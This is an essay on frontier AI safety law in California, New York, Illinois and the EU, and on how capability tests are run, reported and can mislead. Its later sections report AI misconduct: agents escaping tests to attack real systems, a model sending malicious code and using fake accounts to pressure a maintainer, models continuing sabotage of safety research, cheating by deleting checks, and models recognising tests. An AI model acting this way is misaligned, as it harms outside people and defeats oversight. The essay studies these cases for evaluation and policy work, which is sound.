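In an early dispute, the two sides agreed on most of the facts about a model but disagreed about what one such promise required the developer to do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cyber capability, and the group argued that the company's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was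 complying with the law.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". It adds that the law does not require a company's commitments to be sufficient, and that a company can drop one by publishing a new framework. It also notes that even Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

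*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check what they say. Several contributors have since changed jobs, one to the California office that receives the reports and another to Anthropic, but the report also identifies work left to do. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incoming reports, and they think it needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem and better information about serious incidents.

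SB 53 currently relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they report, despite the ambition to "trust but verify." The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company's records. The Attorney General can probably get documents in a lawsuit, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation.

### What New York and Illinois add

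New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of it repeats California's SB 53 word for word, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley, calls some of its provisions a marked departure. Under the New York law, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, while the California law uses "describes" and "approaches". A court might give this difference in wording considerable weight, or none.

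The period for reporting incidents is also shorter and starts sooner. A developer must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. The state also has to agree to a large developer's schedule for reporting on internal use.

The biggest difference from California's law is that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, with the power to write rules. The office can consider requiring more disclosure, including information after an incident. Large developers must register with it and name their significant owners. It will publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders will at least know which companies accept that the law applies to them. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, a strange omission given how closely it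 otherwise copies California's law, so safety researchers in New York will have to look for protection in other laws.

Illinois kept California's whistleblower rules and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That is optimistic, because the format doesn't make a vague summary more informative, but it would make it easier to compare companies or notice that a number has changed between releases.

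### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing. A developer that ran no serious tests would therefore be breaking the law even if it had never promised to run any. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and sets no revenue threshold.

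The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies must comply with the EU AI Act whether or not they sign, but may show their compliance in some other way.

A signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its safety framework and a "Model Report" for each model it puts on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and document the testing behind that judgement. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves. A score of 12 out of 40 is hard to question on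 its own, but five transcripts might show that the model was refusing to try, or that a broken tool stopped it at the first step. No American state receives anything like these samples.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code also sets a standard for how hard testers must try to elicit a model's abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise the risk that the model hides its abilities, and match the resources of the people likely to misuse it. Allowing only one attempt per exercise would be difficult to defend under this rule if a criminal would make hundreds, but SB 53 would permit it if the developer's framework did.

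Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to testing the models themselves. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, judged on such things as comparable benchmark performance, or if it can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. Both exceptions seem reasonable in principle, because repeating every test for a minor update would be wasteful and there are few qualified evaluators. But the developer makes the first judgement in both cases, and it has some incentive to decide that its new model is similar enough or that the available evaluators aren't qualified. The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice,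 which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, a case the American definition leaves out.

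The European public, however, gets less information than the public in California. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office may know far more about a model than any American state does, while the European public has to rely on what the company discloses in California.

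### The first European inquiry

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models, order recalls and impose fines. It is considering using these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of test environments in the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the AI Office had questioned both companies, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open that month, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the decision might slip to January.

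The investigation does not establish a breach, and it may first have to determine whether the Act applies at all. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about this, with some arguing that the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind. If they are right, the Act is weakest during the early period when the most capable models are still inside the companies that built them. The Commission could answer that the exemption was meant for experiments that stay in the laboratory, and these did not. Whichever view prevails, the case will clarify the Act's scope more than the Code does.

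### Objections

The redaction rules largely address worries about exposing trade secrets and helping attackers, but they may let developers withhold too much. A developer that considers its elicitation methods valuable can redact them, and readers then can't tell whether the test was any good. The European approach of sending the full report to officials handles this problem better, if the officials can keep the report secure and have the staff to understand it.

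Disclosure laws in the United States also face a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts have long allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, a standard from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*. But in 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought this probably forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A company's view of which risks are catastrophic, and how much of them is tolerable, also looks more like an opinion than a fact, unlike a test score. SB 53 lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, which makes it weak as a safety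 standard but may help it survive in court. A state that dictated the thresholds would be regulating conduct more than speech, but if it also made companies explain and defend them in public, it might invite the challenge that SB 53 seems designed to avoid.

The American laws place a modest burden on developers. Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already publish frameworks and system cards. Latham & Watkins advise that companies already complying in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, approves of SB 53's limited scope in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Europe requires more paperwork. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission on a draft of the Code, objected that reviews every six months would divert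 safety engineers into "producing redundant documentation", and that the draft's demands on access for outside evaluators went far beyond existing practice. The first complaint has some merit, because the people who write these reports often also run the tests. The second mostly reflects how little access developers were giving outside evaluators.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. The argument is strongest for testing methods. If a legislature had written a list of approved hacking exercises into law in 2024, companies would now have to run tests that every leading model passes easily. The argument is weaker as a reason to have no standard at all, since the EU's "state of the art" rule changes as the field does and leaves the choice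 of test open.

The objection with the most political force is that every state will write its own law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a federal statute to replace them. Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that one state's rules on training would in effect govern everyone. A pig farmer can build separate pens to satisfy Californians, but a developer can't spend a billion dollars training a separate model for them.

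The three state laws regulate what developers publish and report, so a company can post one framework and one system card for the whole country. Differences between the laws would be a serious problem if they regulated training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The Reason Foundation had worried about New York's different definition of a frontier model, but the March amendments removed it. The remaining differences are mostly a nuisance. For example, incident deadlines vary, but a company can handle this by always meeting the shortest. Each state also lets a developer satisfy its incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the federal government ever adopts one. New York's new office is the most likely source of real divergence, because it can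 add reporting requirements without new legislation.

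## What makes a safety test clear enough for others to check?

American state laws let developers choose their own tests, and Europe's "state of the art" rule still leaves them many of the details. Testers decide what to measure, which version of the model to test, how much help to give it and who does the marking. A different decision on any of these could have changed the score, so an outsider who wants to check a result has to reconstruct those decisions from whatever the developer wrote down.

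### From a feared harm to a score

The invented developer reported that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, against a threshold of 20. Before picking any exercises, its staff should have written a threat model, which describes the harm they were worried about, including who would attack, what they would attack, and which part of the job the attackers can't manage today. A gang that locks up small firms' files for ransom and a government trying to shut down a power grid need different kinds of help, so the same 40 exercises are unlikely to represent both.

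The staff then have to say which ability they are measuring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed international advice on this. Nine countries and the EU produced it for outside evaluators. It recommends defining the ability precisely and in advance, and measuring its components separately. "Hacking" is too broad by that standard, because finding a flaw in unfamiliar software and moving through a network after getting in are different skills. If only ten of the 40 exercises tested the second skill, a total score of 12 could include all ten.

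The exercises must also work as intended. Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. According to the International Network, they may look up the answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or delete the checks that their work was failing. Faulty exercises can also lower the score. Testers find both problems mainly by reading transcripts.

The tested model should also be the version that the developer releases. The same model can perform differently on different services, because some providers compress its weights to save money or limit how much text it can take in at once. An evaluator who gets a much lower score than the developer reported may be testing a worse copy.

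Elicitation is mostly trial and error. Testers change the set-up and keep whatever raises the score. If they do this on the same tasks they later report, they fit their methods to those tasks and the score comes out too high. The International Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It suggests setting aside two to five tasks for early experiments, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the final run. These are rules of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages. In safety tests, however, a developer that wants to release a model has little commercial reason to spend another month finding out how well it can hack, so readers should worry at least as much about too little elicitation as about too much tuning.

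Hacking exercises are fairly easy to score because a computer can check whether the model found the hidden piece of information. But a model that succeeds once in ten attempts scores 0.1 if testers average the attempts, 1 if any success counts, and 0 if they require a majority. Written answers are harder to mark, and testers often give the job to a second model with a marking guide. They then need to compare a sample of its marks with those of human experts.

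A score of 12 out of 40 is still hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. If professional penetration testers solve ten in a week, the model's score is alarming, but if first-year students solve 30 in an afternoon, this test gives no reason for alarm. The comparison can also mislead if the people were tired, badly paid or missing tools that the model had.

Finally, the developer needs to set the threshold before it sees the score. A company that picks 20 after learning that its model scored 12 has chosen a limit it already knows it can meet. Researchers in medicine and psychology address this problem by preregistering their studies, which means filing a dated plan before collecting data. A developer's plan should also cover what happens if the model reaches 20, who decides, and how long they have. If the results arrive the night before a launch the company has already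 advertised, even a well-designed test may have little effect on the decision.

### Five kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions with multiple-choice or written answers. It measures knowledge and short chains of reasoning, and anyone with the questions and access to the model can repeat it within hours. But a model that can explain how an attack works may still be unable to carry one out. The International Network also warns that automatic marking leads testers to measure what a machine can mark easily, which may not be what they wanted to know.

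In an agent task, the model gets a goal, some software tools and a sealed-off computer, and works by itself for minutes or days. The invented developer's exercises are agent tasks. They test whether the model can plan, notice its mistakes and finish. The score depends on the model, the surrounding software and the computing budget. Each task takes so much work to build that testers rarely have many.

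Red teaming can prove that a failure exists, but it can't easily show how often failures occur, because the attackers focus on areas where they have already found a weakness.

Safeguard tests measure a developer's defences, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request or how many hours an expert needs to get past the model's refusals. A clear report gives the model's ability with safeguards off and, separately, the strength of the safeguards.

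A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Governments want to know whether a model makes a dangerous person more able to do harm with weapons, and this kind of trial comes closest to measuring that. It is slow and expensive, and testing people on the dangerous tasks themselves would be unethical, so researchers have to use harmless tasks that resemble them.

### What can 50 failures prove?

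Suppose the developer gives its model one very hard exercise 50 times, and the model fails every time. The measured success rate is zero, but the true rate could well be higher, because a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would fail 50 times in a row about a third of the time.

When a model fails all 50 runs of a test, statisticians ask how high its success rate could be before that result became surprising. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.058. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 6%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound.

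Strong claims are also expensive to support. By the same shortcut, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a success to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If the model succeeds once, the developer needs about 4,700 runs in total. At an assumed $100 per run, 3,000 runs would cost $300,000 for one exercise.

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The developer's 50 failed attempts don't rule out a success rate of just under 6%, and at that rate an attacker making 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

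All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions often fail. If a broken tool stops the model every time, 3,000 failures provide hardly more evidence than one. An average success rate of 2% might also mean that the model always solves one exercise in 50 and never solves the other 49, in which case repeated attempts would not help an attacker on most targets. But real attackers learn from each failure and pick the easiest target, so they may do better than the formula predicts.

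The score of 12 out of 40 also has a margin of error. If the exercises are a fair sample of some larger class, a standard calculation (the Wilson interval) puts the model's success rate on that class between about 18% and 45%. That whole range is below the threshold of 20 exercises, or 50%. If the model had solved 16, the range would have been 26% to 55%, and the developer couldn't have been confident that the model was below the threshold.

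Now suppose the developer follows good practice by tuning its methods on 30 exercises and keeping only ten for the final run. If the model solves three of the ten, the range is 11% to 60%, which includes the threshold. The result is less conclusive even though the procedure is more careful, and the only real fix is to build more exercises. Rerunning the same ten would show how consistently the model performs on them, but little about how it would do on a new one.

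Better statistics can help somewhat. NIST, the US government's standards institute, analysed the scores of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. It found that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty in the scores more precisely than current techniques.

### A trial with 153 novices

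In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block some dangerous answers, were off.

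The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous organism. The organisers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

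The main question, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

The other results lean the opposite way. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They disclose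 that they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered result.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The work proved much harder than expected, which left the trial with only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion of the whole procedure but probably gave a modest benefit.

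Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so even those who succeeded hadn't shown that they could make a virus on their own. Many also used the models poorly. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Participants with more practice or newer models might have done better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They published it six months after the last session, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

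Critics can examine more of this trial than of most entries in a system card. The team published its plan and its analysis code. It also disclosed that it lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial and replaced the statistical test it had first registered, in both cases before learning who was in which group. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Because the paper discloses these changes and the industry funding, readers can decide how much they matter.

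### Inspect and the official guidance

A computer-based test is easier to repeat when both parties use the same software. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made its testing toolkit, Inspect, free for anyone to use and modify. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, many of the institute's own frontier tests run on it. A tester supplies the tasks, the method for attempting them and the scoring rule. UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation describes ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving the model tools, holding longer conversations and using another model to mark answers, along with a viewer for the results. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report. UK AISI presented it as a first step towards shared standards of measurement, which the field lacked.

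If the invented developer published its Inspect code, a rival or a university could run the 40 exercises under the same settings, though rerunning them in Inspect wouldn't show whether the exercises were worth running. The International Network advises evaluators to keep complete logs, record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and label each run as debugging, development or final. Those labels would help an auditor catch a developer that ran its exercises five times and reported the lowest score, if the auditor got all five logs.

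In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released draft guidance called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out its scope, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and meant for technical staff, and NIST acknowledges that tests of this kind can't meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered the centre findings on the reliability of AI agents. An average score can easily hide differences in reliability. An agent that solves the same three tasks out of ten every time poses a different risk from one that solves a random three, though their average scores are the same. The International Network's own advice, published in July, built on the January draft.

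That draft deals only with automated benchmarks, and the International Network's advice has nearly the same scope. An earlier American draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a separate draft on uplift trials, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "superintelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that word instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's acronym is now CAISSI. The new name does not change how capable a model must be for the guidance to apply.

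### What a report has to state

A well-run test doesn't help outsiders if the developer describes it in only two sentences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to address this, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard is partly modelled on CONSORT, the checklist for reporting medical trials, which Hong and colleagues also followed. The paper also cites two companies whose evidence nobody could examine: Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years.

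Even a familiar benchmark can mislead readers if the developer reports too little about how it ran the test. For its o3 model, OpenAI used a published test about laboratory protocols but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can make a test more valuable. But the new scores can't be compared directly with scores on the original version, so the developer has to document exactly what it changed.

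Most of the items below come from STREAM. To let someone else repeat or judge a test, a report has to state:

- the harm in view, and how the tested ability would contribute to it
- which results would show that the model has the dangerous ability, which would show that it lacks it, and whether the developer fixed them in advance
- the number and type of tasks, with at least one example and the model's answer
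- how the marking works and who checked it, including how often human markers agreed, or how an automatic marker compared with people
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the elicitation: instructions, tools, number of attempts, time or computing budget, and any extra training
- typical and best scores, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions
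- how people performed, who they were and how their test differed from the model's, or why the developer made no such comparison and what it used instead
- the conclusion, the evidence behind it, and what would prove it wrong
- what the developer expects from models in the near future
- how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them

The International Network would add a record of every setting that testers tried and discarded. This record would be too long for most system cards, but a developer could publish it separately or keep it for an auditor.

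Companies are probably least keen to include the last item, though it takes almost no effort to write. If two members of the invented developer's safety team thought the exercises were too easy for the model to fail, readers would learn more from one sentence reporting this than from another page of charts. That sentence would also be embarrassing, and a company that expects lawsuits may prefer to leave it out.

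STREAM's first version covers only benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend to hacking. It measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a set of exercises that are nothing like what a competent attacker would do.

### Publishing tasks can ruin them

The list calls for only one example task. Readers would need all 40 to tell whether the exercises resemble real attacks, but developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, so published exercises and their solutions may end up in the next model's training data. The model's score would then partly reflect memory and might overstate its dangerous abilities. Publishing the exercises could also make a model look safer than it is. A developer could train its model to refuse those particular questions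 and get a low score, while slightly different questions might still get dangerous answers.

A second problem with chemical and biological tasks is that sharing them could help an attacker. A good set of questions about making a weapon shows which steps are hard, and the marking guide explains how to do them. Even without the answers, the questions could give an attacker useful leads. Hacking exercises are safer to share if they use invented systems, but not if they use a real, unpatched flaw in widely used software.

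As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave hazardous details out of its public report, show them to an independent body such as a national AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. This would require few new arrangements, because several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes. Readers would have to trust the institute instead of the company, which is an improvement if the statement describes what the institute's staff saw and whether they ran any tests themselves. Without those details, readers can't tell how thorough the review was.

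Testers can also keep their tasks private and run developers' models on them. NIST has begun a voluntary programme of this kind, using data the models' developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with a limited number of models and tasks, and that NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results.

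A test gets harder to keep secret as more people need it. In October 2026 Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says it is meant to help government agencies work out how risky a model is in chemistry. Sharing one test lets agencies compare results, but a hazardous question is more likely to leak as more agencies hold it. Some of this difficulty eases with time, because testers can publish harmless exercises once they have replaced them, and outsiders can then see what a score of 12 out of 40 meant.

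## When does a passed test fail to show that a model is safe?

Suppose the invented developer's system card now meets all of STREAM's criteria, and an outsider has used the logs to confirm the score of 12 out of 40. Readers could still misjudge what the model can do. In a test of dangerous abilities, a "pass" means the model failed at the exercises, and models fail for many reasons besides lack of ability.

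### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a realistic practice network even once, and testers confirm that it didn't cheat, then it can break into networks of that kind. But repeated failures don't prove that a model lacks this ability, because each one shows only that the model did not solve this exercise with the instructions, tools and time it was given. More runs put a tighter limit on the success rate, as in the earlier example of 50 straight failures, but the limit holds only for that set-up, and someone using the same model with better software might succeed at the first attempt.

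UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests from alignment tests, which try to establish whether a model will misbehave. Alignment tests are subject to an extra difficulty, because a model might misbehave only in rare circumstances and testers have to guess which. When UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research unprompted, none did. When it then put models in situations where sabotage was already under way, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The first test had not revealed this difference between the two models.

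### Testers who stop too early

Weak elicitation is probably the most common cause of a misleading pass. Testers can easily use instructions that suit a different model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can recognise tests, found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could perform little better than chance on others.

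A test can also miss unsafe behaviour if it ends early because the model has reached the limit on how much text it can handle. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study of eight models, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8% of runs. But in 153 of 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it reached this limit before finishing the test. The researchers think the rate could have been higher in longer runs.

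A verifier can raise the budget and see whether the score keeps rising. If the invented developer's model solves 12 exercises with $100 of computing on each and 17 with $1,000, the budget was limiting the first score. A second team with its own tools can also check the result, since it is unlikely to have exactly the same blind spots. But neither team can try a technique that hasn't been invented yet, and a company that has released its model's weights can't take them back when someone invents one.

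### Exercises the model has already seen

Test material can leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. A false pass is then most likely in tests of behaviour, because a model can learn the right response to one scenario without learning to behave well in others.

Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's own hacking tests, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the full transcript of the case it found most worrying. It also added similar scenarios to its pre-release tests. Outside researchers can now study the transcript, but it could also end up in future models' training data. If a later model behaves perfectly in a replay, it may have improved, or it may only have learned that scenario from the transcript.

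Anthropic partly dealt with this by scoring its models on a "held-out" test, one it had kept out of training. On that test, more alignment training reduced the models' tendency to twist evidence in favour of carrying on, which is better evidence than improvement on a familiar test. An outsider can do something similar by writing new exercises of the same difficulty and comparing scores. A much higher score on the old exercises suggests that the model remembered them. Searching the training data would be more direct, but few outsiders can see it. Even a full search could miss training on thousands of exercises that resemble the test without copying it.

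### The version on the test bench

UK AISI's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5 used a pre-release snapshot. Later training can make a model's behaviour better or worse, so a pass for the snapshot is only indirect evidence about the released model.

An outsider can check whether the released model matches the tested one by rerunning a sample of the exercises on it and looking for differences larger than chance would produce. Proof that the weights match would be stronger evidence. But a model with the same weights can behave differently when the software around it changes. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, which it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, all of which happened with those filters off. A verifier therefore needs to ask which customers and employees get the model without the filters.

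### Tests that the best models outgrow

Researchers call a test saturated when models score too close to the maximum for the scores to reflect differences in capability. If a developer's old and new models each solve 39 of 40 exercises, the new one may be far more capable, but the developer could still truthfully report "no significant increase over our previous model".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run short of hard tasks for its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind its original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. That was enough at first, but by March 2026 few of the tasks were still hard enough to test the latest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated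 AI capabilities (again)*, gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A safety claim depends on the upper end of that range, which was more than five times the estimate.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. The report's title also includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

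Testing models on long tasks is expensive. If METR wanted two professionals to attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 27 hours, it would have to pay for 2,700 hours of skilled work before testing any models, and the tasks might become too easy for models within months. Work without a checkable answer is even harder to test, because people have to judge it. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

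Outsiders disagree about how far to trust the horizon figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever assumptions were used. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error the size of the usual difference between two skilled people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62.

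Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use by their own staff. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do a researcher's whole job. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can pick the tidy tasks that models are good at.

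A verifier can reject any claim of "no increase" based on a test where both models scored near the top, and can ask how many exercises no model has solved yet. If models have solved them all, the developer has to build harder ones or admit that the test can't rule out the ability.

### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. The researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model that has it may behave better in a test than in real use. It may also behave worse if it treats the test as a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

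Some of the best evidence on this comes from an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that its Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of them. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

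Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated person. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake, so they replayed the episode. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, removed the wording that made real people sound simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was real, and others stated outright that the attack was out of scope. The model then continued from the edited summary, while a second AI system faked the internet's responses so that nobody could get hurt. They ran the replay 25 times for each of nine levels of clarification.

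Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet with only about four, the model usually said the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person when the researchers paused to ask. A developer that tested the model only by asking it questions would therefore have recorded a pass. A separate section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better than the clarifications, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

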